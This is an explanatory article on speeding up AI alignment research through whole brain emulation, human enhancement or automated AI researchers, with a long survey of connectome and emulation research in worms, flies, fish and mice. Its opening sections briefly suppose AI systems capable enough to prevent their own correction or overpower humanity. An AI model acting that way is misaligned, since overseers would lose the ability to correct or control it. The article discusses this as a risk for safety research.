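# Buying time for AI alignment research with brain emulations, enhanced humans or automated researchers

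## What does it mean to buy research time?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, both present systems and ones more capable than people. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful. Some researchers expect capabilities research to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then superintelligence, before alignment research is ready for either. AGI means AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do, and superintelligence would far exceed people at that work.

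One response is to slow capabilities research, which would give alignment researchers more years to work. Another is to get more alignment research done in the years that remain. Three common proposals for doing this are to run computer emulations of human researchers faster than a biological brain, to make people more intelligent, and to hand the research to AI systems. Each would buy research time in a different sense.

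### Why the order of events matters

When a present-day AI model misbehaves, its developer can withdraw it, look for the cause and train it again. If a system were capable enough to prevent its own correction, people would depend on it choosing not to use its power against them. Alignment research has to be good enough before such a system exists, because a discovery made even a year later might be of no use.

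In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built, from its safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Alignment research widens the range, while restraint by companies or governments holds the frontier back. This is harder when there are several developers, because one developer's caution does not bind the others, and each has reason to fear that a rival will keep going. A developer's lead time, the months or years it is ahead of its nearest rival, therefore limits how long it can stop to work on safety without losing first place.

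Capabilities research and alignment research may also start to progress at very different rates. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes one feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that makes AI more capable, and another in which safe AI systems help make the next, stronger ones safe. Capabilities research might use plentiful AI labour while alignment research still depends on people, who Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* notes are "slow, and scarce". In that case, people will run out of time to solve alignment unless the problem is small or someone holds back frontier AI development.

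AI has begun to contribute to the research that makes AI more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that it cannot assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gives the same worry as a reason to automate alignment research too.

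### Number, speed and ability

The phrase "more research" conflates three quantities. Number is how many researchers work at once, speed is how many times faster than an ordinary human each of them thinks, and ability is what a researcher can work out given unlimited time. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares these to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking more cakes, baking a cake faster or baking better cakes. Bostrom calls minds that excel in these ways collective, speed and quality superintelligences, respectively.

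Even in a trivial task such as finding a fact on the internet, making one researcher faster differs from adding more researchers. Someone who thought and acted ten times faster would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one of them alone. A fast researcher can also replace a group by doing its jobs one after another, with no meetings, but the reverse doesn't work when each step needs the result of the last. The guide allows one exception, which is that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but says a single fast system could partly make up for this by taking up varied approaches in turn.

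Research labour is usually measured in researcher-years, which count ten people working for one year the same as one person working for ten. The unit therefore doesn't show how long the work takes, and neither do measures of AI labour. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio doesn't measure how much sooner a given project ends, and OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress would probably lag behind such figures.

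AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" by both number and speed. With 5% of its computing budget, a company could run the system as 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast. Together, the agents could do 900 times as much coding as the engineers, but they would finish a series of tasks only 30 times as fast if each task had to wait for the one before it.

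### Three routes

Whole brain emulation would create a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Because the model would be software, its operators could copy it and run it on faster hardware. Emulation would therefore mainly increase how fast researchers work, and also how many there are, while their ability would stay close to the original person's. Carlsmith classes emulation as enhanced human labour, even though it runs on computers, because a faithful copy would keep the person's motives, so nobody would have to train good ones from scratch. No one has yet emulated a human brain, and according to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the first emulations would be slow and expensive to run.

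Human intelligence amplification covers any method of making people markedly better at solving hard problems, such as genetic selection or brain implants. It mainly changes ability, since an enhanced person still has a biological brain that nobody can copy or run at ten times the rate. The methods may also take a long time to develop. The case for amplification is that alignment research may be limited by researchers' ability. Carlsmith quotes a January 2024 strategy statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. According to the statement, MIRI's leaders Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability" and should enhance human minds first. As Carlsmith understands their plan, a global pause in AI development would come before the enhancement,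 which could otherwise arrive too late.

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and writes up alignment experiments with little human help. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call the gradual automation of alignment research a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, though they argue that it could go badly wrong. Automation first increases the number of researchers, because once one agent can do the work, its developer can run as many as the chips allow. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which agents did 800 hours of research in five days, equivalent to nearly seven agents working around the clock. Agents may also become faster, and more capable with each new generation of models.

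For this third route, Carlsmith argues that building an AI system that does alignment research safely, at the level of the best human experts, is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who could build the superintelligence could therefore build the automated researcher first and use it to help with the rest. The argument does not establish that either can be built. An automated researcher does not inherit human motives, so its developers face part of the alignment problem before they can use it.

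Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can radically improve safety but cannot yet overpower humanity, given the precautions around them. If developers can pause only briefly, pausing at that point would give these systems time to do safety research, which an earlier pause would not. Carlsmith is unsure whether the sweet spot exists or would last long enough to be useful.

### Why more people may not be enough

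Serial time is the calendar time needed for steps that must follow one another, however many people help. In 2022 Soares illustrated why it matters with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year chunks that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 form four 25-year chunks, none of which can be finished faster.

The arithmetic is worth doing for teams of different sizes, with everyone working at ordinary human speed. Twenty people would need 50 years to get through 1,000 researcher-years. Forty people would need 25: four of them take the long chunks, and the other 36 each work through five short ones. Past that point recruitment achieves nothing. A team of 184 could clear every short chunk in the first five years, and 180 of its members would then have twenty years to wait. Ten thousand people would also need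 25 years. (Soares did not expect perfect efficiency. He thought a more realistic way to get the 900 years done was 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.)

If AGI is 26 years away, the project can finish with a year to spare. If something brings AGI forward by two years, each long chunk stops a year short of its end. The field could by then have completed all 900 parallel years and 96 of the 100 serial ones, and still have no solution. Soares aimed the model at researchers who defend work that advances AI capabilities by saying that it advances alignment even more. He argues that such work uses up scarce serial time to speed up parallel work that wasn't holding the project back.

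In this model, making researchers faster has a different effect from adding more of them. If every researcher thought ten times faster, and only thinking time limited their progress, a 25-year chunk would take two and a half years. Speeding up only the four people on the long chunks would cut the whole project to five years, because the ordinary researchers' short chunks would still take that long. The model doesn't include ability, but someone who saw the right idea early might shorten a long chunk, or complete one that nobody else could complete in any length of time.

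Soares chose his numbers for illustration and said that his real picture was more complicated. He based his belief in long serial chunks on the history of science. He doubted that anyone could have reached general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without some researcher withdrawing for years to rework the basic concepts. He also thought that fields tend to build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, raised on the old framework but young enough to see past it, replaces those concepts. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years of frantic effort by a huge field will not be enough.

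He accepted that some alignment work is easy to divide among many people, especially observing how existing AI systems behave. How much of the field is like this is still disputed. The more alignment resembles ordinary engineering, the shorter the long chunks become and the more useful extra people are.

### Four years into four thousand

The idea of using emulations to do more research in less calendar time predates Soares's model. Anna Salamon presented it at AGI-11, a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, in a talk that MIRI (2014) lists as joint work with Carl Shulman. Both were on the institute's staff at the time.

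In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon imagined an arms race in which one side is months or years ahead. Her example was the atomic bomb, for which she estimated that the United States was four years ahead of the next country. If the leader reaches emulation first and has enough hardware, it could run its emulations a hundred or a thousand times faster than a person thinks. At a thousandfold speed-up, a four-year lead would give each emulated researcher four thousand years to design careful safety measures before the rival catches up.

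Whether a thousandfold speed-up is possible depends on brains and hardware, but the argument can still work with a much smaller one. During a four-year lead, a hundredfold speed-up would give four hundred years of thinking time, and a speed-up of only 6.25 times would be enough for one of Soares's 25-year chunks. The other conditions are harder to relax. The leader has to keep its lead while it works on safety, and it has to want to use the lead that way. The research also has to be limited mainly by thinking speed, since a month-long experiment still takes a month when an emulation runs it.

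Speed was only one reason for preferring emulations. People already know a good deal about human psychology, so an organisation could choose whom to emulate, and design the institutions they would work in, before the technology arrived. It could test each emulated person repeatedly from the same starting state, learn how they behave in a given role, and copy those who do well. It could also save a copy of someone at peak productivity and go back to it later. Saved copies might also help with Soares's problem of researchers who grow old inside a bad framework, if a younger copy could start afresh, though Salamon did not make that claim.

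Two further reasons concern the AI that emulated researchers would go on to build. Salamon's abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* suggested that many copies of fast emulations could more easily monitor later, less humanlike AI. They would also have far more thinking time for each unit of computing power, which would favour a deep theoretical understanding of AI over brute force. To a researcher running at a thousand times human speed, computers and any AI programs running on them would seem a thousand times slower.

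Salamon judged that emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, but she was least sure whether anyone could make it come first. Emulation needs fast hardware, brain imaging, and computational neuroscience to turn the images into a working model. She thought hardware was hard to influence and computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, so extra funding for computational neuroscience might make emulation arrive sooner. But progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI, and she did not know whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more. She concluded that accelerating emulation was at least worth investigating.

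Her doubt is about differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen points out that informed people often disagree about which technologies to slow and which to speed up. Some think brain-computer interfaces are clearly protective because they might put people on a more equal footing with AI, while others think companies or governments could use them to dominate the people who wear them. Bostrom's 2002 paper, which introduced the term, listed superintelligence itself among the technologies especially worth promoting, partly because it might reduce the risks of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now.

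The difficulty is clearest with automated research, because one system can serve both purposes. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and intends to use it to advance both deep learning and alignment.

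## What have connectome projects shown about emulating brains?

A whole brain emulation would start from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses where they pass signals to one another. Researchers have completed connectomes of a worm and several fruit flies and are finishing one of a young fish, but they have mapped only tiny pieces of mouse and human brain. This work is the best evidence on whether a connectome is enough to make a working copy of a brain. It has not been enough for the worm. For the fly, a model built from little more than the connectome makes some good predictions, but nobody has emulated a fly either.

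### How researchers map a brain

The usual method of mapping a connectome destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians preserve the structure of the dead tissue with chemicals and then cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. An electron microscope images each section finely enough to show individual synapses. A fruit fly's brain is about the size of a poppy seed, yet Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

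Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from section to section. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one of Google's programs, a neural network that starts at a single pixel and finds all the others belonging to the same object. Such programs still break some neurons into pieces and merge others, so people have to check and correct the results. This proofreading still takes years for a fly's connectome.

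In 2018, reconstructing one fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work, and by 2021 better software had cut this to 19 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the whole mapping process cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome and roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. Mammalian neurons remain harder to reconstruct because they are larger and have more complicated shapes.

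Instead of slicing tissue very thinly, researchers can use expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue with a gel until synapses are visible under a light microscope. They can also label particular proteins, which are mostly invisible in electron microscopy, and give neurons molecular barcodes that help software match up pieces of the same neuron. But the method is newer, and nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopy.

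### What a map leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect. To build a running model from it, modellers must also choose an equation for how each neuron responds to its input, and give each synapse a strength and a sign (whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron). These properties depend on transmitters, receptors and ion channels that barely show up in electron microscope images, so modellers estimate them from other data.

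The most useful data come from living animals. In calcium imaging, researchers alter neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. In optogenetics, they add light-sensitive proteins to chosen neurons, switch those neurons on or off with light, and watch what changes elsewhere. A fuller model would also include gap junctions, which link neurons electrically, and neuropeptides, chemical signals that can act well beyond a single synapse. It would need update rules for learning and memory, and a body to supply sensations and carry out movements. Nobody yet knows how much of this a faithful emulation requires.

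Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation, and give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one.

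### Progress from worm to mouse

Most of the counts below come from Zanichelli and colleagues. Those for the male fly come from Januszewski and Jain.

| Nervous system | Neurons | Synapses mapped | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans* | 302 | about 5,000, plus 600 gap junctions | Complete in 1986; about ten more datasets since |
| Larval zebrafish brain | about 100,000 | no final count | Whole brain imaged by 2022; proofreading unfinished in September 2026 |
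| Female fruit fly brain | about 140,000 | over 50 million | Complete in 2024 (the FlyWire project) |
| Male fruit fly brain and nerve cord | over 166,000 | 125 million | Complete in September 2026 |
| Mouse brain | about 70 million | 523 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human brain | about 86 billion | mostly unchecked | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain |

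Researchers have had a map of the worm's nervous system for forty years but still have no faithful emulation of it. John White and colleagues spent 15 years making the map, tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed images and combining sections from five animals. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl, but its neurons drive the body without receiving sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, added that feedback, but it covers 136 of the neurons and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards a chemical.

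In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the worms' biology. The networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Extending this to roughly two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

A 2023 experiment by Randi and colleagues helps explain why the wiring map has not been enough to emulate the worm. They stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation includes them. Up to half of the synaptic connections also differ between worms of the same age.

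Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on small-animal emulation at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. This is a reasonable conclusion from the worm's history, but the worm may be unusually hard to simulate from its wiring. Most of its neurons do not fire the all-or-nothing spikes that neurons in flies, fish and people use, and it relies heavily on signals outside synapses.

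Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can film most of a living fish's brain and then map the wiring of the same brain. The 2025 ZAPBench dataset contains two hours of activity from over 70,000 neurons in one fish, sampled about once a second while the fish responded to changing images. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a preliminary release of Fish Fire&Wire, which combines activity and wiring from a single larva. With such data, modellers can check directly whether a neuron's connections explain its activity. A small earlier study gave some reason for hope. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem, built a very simple model from the wiring, and correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish.

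A female fruit fly connectome published in *Nature* in June 2026 covers both the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and identifies which organs and muscles the cells serve. The neurons that control a body part get their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. The brain's cognitive regions have only a weak influence on these local loops. The researchers inferred this by simulating how signals would spread through the wiring, and they still have to test the loops in live flies. If they are right, a model of the brain alone leaves out much of what produces a fly's movements.

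The male connectome followed in September after a decade of work. With complete maps of both sexes, researchers can also start measuring how much one fly's wiring differs from another's.

Researchers have achieved almost none of what they have done for the fly in a whole mouse brain. The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped a cubic millimetre of that region, but people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. Images of the whole brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would fill about an exabyte (a million terabytes) before compression. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate that a complete map will take another 10 to 15 years.

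Even then, researchers would have little recorded activity to compare with it. The largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and sample them twice a second, which is too slow to detect individual spikes. The human fragment is even less complete. People have fully proofread 104 of its approximately 16,000 identified cells.

### What the fly models predict

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a running model of about 127,400 neurons. They treated every neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, one of the simplest models that is still biologically plausible. The unit's voltage rests at −52 millivolts. Excitatory input pushes it up, inhibitory input pushes it down, and in between it leaks back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the unit fires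 and resets. Between spikes, the voltage *v* follows

*dv/dt* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*<sub>rest</sub>)) / *T*

where *T* is 20 milliseconds and *g* is the accumulated input, which fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. When a neighbouring neuron fires, it changes *g* by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two. That 0.275 is the only number the team tuned, using what earlier experiments had shown about feeding. The synapse counts came from the connectome, the signs from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter, and the rest from earlier studies.

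The main test was whether a taste signal in the model would reach a neuron that controls movement. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 shuffled versions, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

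Next they compared the model with live flies, using optogenetics to switch on 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted no movement for the other 95, and was wrong about four. Getting 101 of 106 right is impressive, but it slightly overstates the model's accuracy, since predicting no movement every time would have been right for 92.

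Some of the other predictions were harder to guess. Earlier work had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. But the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding movements, and in live flies they did. In the circuit that makes flies groom their antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. Nobody could have inferred from those counts alone that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, but the model predicted this and imaging confirmed it.

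Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% excluding the large screen of 106 types. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so activating an inhibitory neuron has no effect, whereas in a real fly it might quiet a neuron that was already inhibiting others. The model also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. The model does not represent hunger and cannot learn. It can predict where a signal will go over a short period, but not how a fly will behave over a whole day.

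Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from connectome data but did not know the synapse strengths or how fast the neurons respond. To find these values, they trained the network on frames from an animated film to detect motion, which the real circuit is known to do. Shiu and colleagues count 734 free parameters in this kind of model and one in their own.

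After training, the model's neurons reproduced known features of the real system, such as cells that respond to brightening or darkening and cells that prefer one direction of movement. When Lappalainen and colleagues removed the correct synaptic signs or the connectome structure, the model performed worse. This method needs a known task to train on, but nobody knows what most circuits in a brain do, as Ila Fiete of MIT points out in the McGovern Institute article.

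### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its video showed an animation of brain activity beside a virtual fly that followed a taste trail, stopped to clean dust off its antennae and then ate. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims.

The simulated fly's brain was the connectome-based model by Shiu and colleagues. (Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering.) Eon added the Lappalainen visual model, though it concedes that the visual activity is "somewhat decorative" and hardly affects what the fly does. The body came from NeuroMechFly, an existing physics simulation with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly. NeuroMechFly also provided the leg controllers, which their developers had trained to imitate real flies walking.

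Every 15 milliseconds, the software passed sensory signals from the body to the brain model and commands back to the body. The commands came from a handful of descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body. One type set the forward speed, two other types controlled steering, and further neurons triggered grooming and feeding. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, and a nerve cord that turns their signals into leg movements. Eon did not model the nerve cord, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the body. They compare this to predicting a car's motion from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

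Eon also acknowledges that its model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and that the result does not prove that structure alone can recover a fly's full behaviour. Shiu told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that it was fair to say the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

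Critics objected that the video could not show whether the brain model was any good. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body that can already walk can turn almost any input into fly-like behavior. The setting was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia Research Campus, said that a random network attached to NeuroMechFly in this way might also produce walking. Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to check whether its model did better than a random network.

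The video added little to the evidence from 2024. That year's model, which had no body, had already linked sugar to feeding neurons and touch to grooming neurons, and researchers had tested those links in live flies. Eon's contribution was to connect the parts in a loop, which is useful engineering and may help later models.

### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx*, a preprint in which they demonstrated the critics' point experimentally. They connected a simulated worm connectome to a simulated fly body and got the body to walk like a fly.

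They connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The researchers trained this network by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, until the legs copied recordings of real flies. They never adjusted the worm connectome. The joint movements and leg coordination were highly realistic, although worms have no legs and a fly's legs alone need more motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total.

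Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can behave like an animal without working like one. All the learning took place in the network between the worm connectome and the legs, and they think a randomly connected network could have replaced the connectome just as well. They did not test this, and their reviewers at *eLife* asked for that control. One reviewer noted that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the connectome may have supplied a useful rhythm. Another suspected that the result would be harder to repeat for less rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight.

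The sphinx was not a copy of Eon's system either. Eon used a fly's connectome, with selected neurons whose functions experiments had established, and set many of the connections to the body by hand. But the sphinx does show that realistic walking alone is very weak evidence that a brain model is right. This doesn't discredit connectome models in general. The 2024 fly model passed the kind of control that the sphinx lacks, since shuffling its connections destroyed the result. It also made predictions about particular neurons that could have turned out wrong.

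A good test of an emulation therefore has to examine its internal workings. Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, wants researchers to check whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as the animal's, including when the animal is not performing a task. Researchers can also silence the same neuron in both and compare the effects. Even so, a question from one of the *eLife* reviewers remains open: if the study's researchers had used a fly's brain and had not known in advance that their model was meaningless, how would they have found out?

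The same problem would arise with an emulated person. Language models already imitate people's writing, so an emulation that talked like the original researcher might not reason like them or share their motives. People could rely on Carlsmith's point about inherited motives only if they could show that the copy was faithful.

### The shortage of data

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware or algorithms. A single graphics processor can already simulate an insect's whole nervous system. A mouse simulation would need one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the largest single processor held in 2025, and fast links between processors. Solving that serious engineering problem would still leave researchers without the data they need to set the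 model's values.

As of 2025, nobody had recorded the activity of more than 90% of the neurons in any brain at once with single-neuron resolution. The best recordings covered about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain and half of the worm's nervous system. They lasted minutes or hours and were usually too slow to catch every spike. Recording alone is often not enough to determine a model's parameters, because different settings can produce the same activity, so researchers also need to stimulate neurons and measure the effects. The zebrafish data matter because very few datasets combine wiring and activity from the same animal.

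Mapping and recording also face different limits. Laboratories can image preserved dead tissue for as long as they need, and AI has made tracing the neurons in those images much cheaper. Recording requires a living brain, where light reaches only a limited depth and faster imaging means covering fewer cells. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of mammalian brains to become feasible, but complete recordings to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure determines activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and using that to fill in the missing activity in larger brains. It is unknown whether rules learned from a fish or a fly would apply to a mammal.

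They are more optimistic about brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies, small fish and bees. According to the summary, emulations of these could arrive within the decade, and one project would probably cost low hundreds of millions of dollars. The forecast comes from people who work in the field and want it to grow. Shiu is one of them, and Zanichelli and colleagues disclose in the web edition of their report that he owns equity in Eon. Fewer than 500 people worked directly on brain emulation in 2025.

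A project on that scale could show things that no existing model can, such as how much a model improves with more data and which biological details it can safely leave out. These findings would affect every estimate for larger brains. If a fly model needs detailed measurements of neuropeptides and gap junctions to behave correctly, a human model based on wiring alone is unlikely to work.

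## What would it take to emulate a human researcher, and how fast would it think?

Emulating a human researcher would take far more than a model that predicts how a fly reacts to sugar. It would require scanning a human brain, working out how its neurons respond and change, and building a computer large enough to run the result. The computer's speed would determine how much research the emulation could do in a given time.

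In May 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a workshop on brain emulation for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, and Zanichelli and colleagues later took their definition of emulation from it. The roadmap distinguishes a mind emulation, which is accurate enough to produce a mind, from a person emulation, which reproduces one particular person's mind. Speeding up alignment research would require a person emulation, because the aim is to get more of a known researcher's skill and judgement.

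Sandberg and Bostrom thought engineers could probably emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. They would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, as well as the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Similarly, someone can run an old program on a new computer by imitating the old processor, without knowing how the program works. Brains are noisy, so the copy would only have to behave in a way the original person might have.

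This made emulation look like an engineering problem with a clear goal. The roadmap contrasted it with AI, where nobody could measure how much work remained, but AI has since advanced much faster than emulation.

Most of the current estimates below come from the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. They are rough, and the memo's author used Anthropic's Claude model extensively to produce them. Many start from data in the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so agreement between the memo and the report is only a partial check on the estimates.

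### Scanning 170 trillion synapses

A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses, or roughly 2,000 per neuron. If each synapse takes 100 bits to describe, the wiring diagram takes up about two petabytes (two thousand terabytes), which would fit on a hundred large hard disks. The images needed to produce it would take up far more space, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only tens of nanometres across and a scan has to resolve details of about 15 nanometres. At 10 nanometres, the raw images would fill about a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Maximilian Schons, a physician who led the work on the 2025 report, puts all of humanity's data storage at tens to hundreds of zettabytes.

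The best electron microscopes capture 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> voxels 10 nanometres wide, so one microscope would need about 80 years to image it at the faster rate. The Wellcome Trust, a research charity, similarly estimated that 20 microscopes would need five years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger than a mouse's and would take roughly 190,000 to 240,000 microscope-years. To finish in four years, a project would need about 50,000 microscopes, each costing between $0.5 million and $10 million.

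Expansion microscopy is currently slower. One of the best methods, LICONN, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. Existing light microscopes with faster optics capture voxels 56 times as quickly, but not yet at the resolution needed to trace every connection. If engineers could combine that speed with the necessary resolution, a human brain would take 16,000 microscope-years.

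| Method | Microscope-years for one human brain | Rough cost | Proteins it can label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000–240,000 | $100 billion | One or two per section |
| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | 900,000 | No estimate | Up to about 20, in several rounds |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics (not yet built) | 16,000 | $4 billion | Up to about 20, in several rounds |

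The $4 billion figure is probably too low. It is close to the price of the microscopes alone, and it assumes a combination of technologies that nobody has demonstrated. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) extrapolates from the cost of a mouse project and estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, and each later one tens of billions. These estimates include storage and computing, and assume that software does nearly all the proofreading.

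That last assumption matters a lot. In the cubic millimetre of human brain that researchers have imaged, experts spent over 3.5 hours proofreading each neuron. At that pace, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Google's PATHFINDER software may make proofreading about 80 times faster, which would still leave a year's work for nearly two million people. Automation has to be almost complete before anyone can map a human brain, although this is also the part of the work that better AI would help most.

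Schons calculates that a human brain expanded to 24 times its length in each direction would occupy 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes, so technicians would have to cut the brain up, expand and stain the pieces, and image them in parallel. According to the memo, a one-year scan would need 16,000 microscopes and between 1,000 and 2,000 laboratory workers, and a three-month scan would need four times as many of each. The chemical steps take several weeks however much equipment there is.

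Nobody knows which molecules the scan must record. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of one plan for emulation, includes the argument that dozens of kinds of membrane protein probably affect how neurons process information. If so, a scan would have to measure how densely each kind covers every part of the cell. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung hypothesizes that the human brain contains only a few hundred types of cell, each behaving in much the same way wherever it occurs. If he is right, researchers could instead identify each neuron's type from its shape in the scan and look up its other properties.

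The scan destroys the brain, so if a protein the scan had missed later turned out to matter, nobody could go back and measure it. The memo therefore recommends scanning and emulating at least one complete mouse brain before anyone tries a human one. Scanning a person without killing them looks close to impossible, so the first emulated researcher will have to be someone who has already died or is willing to die for the scan. Magnetic resonance imaging is thousands of times too coarse, and the microscopes that can pick out single neurons reach only about a millimetre into the brain.

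### Why the copy has to be able to learn

A scan records the brain's structure at one moment. To turn it into a running emulation, modellers also need to know how neurons behave, and the difficulty depends on how long the emulation has to last.

Over milliseconds to seconds, a neuron receives signals that change its voltage, and it either fires or does not. Neuroscientists have known the equations that describe this process for decades, but they do not know how much detail a faithful copy requires. The simplest approach, which Shiu and colleagues used for the fly, gives each neuron a single voltage. A multi-compartment model gives different parts of the cell their own voltages and takes roughly 100 times as much computation.

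The equations also need values for each cell, and these will be harder to find in people than in flies or fish, because calcium imaging depends on genetic engineering and an implant in a human brain records about a thousand neurons at most. Schons hopes that AI could learn to predict a neuron's activity from its structure, as speech-recognition software learns to turn sound into text from many paired examples. Holler and colleagues provided some support for this in 2021, when they found that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength. But collecting enough training data could be very expensive. OpenAI's speech program Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of recordings, and the MICrONS data from one cubic millimetre of mouse brain cost about $100 million. Schons calls the approach speculative and unproven.

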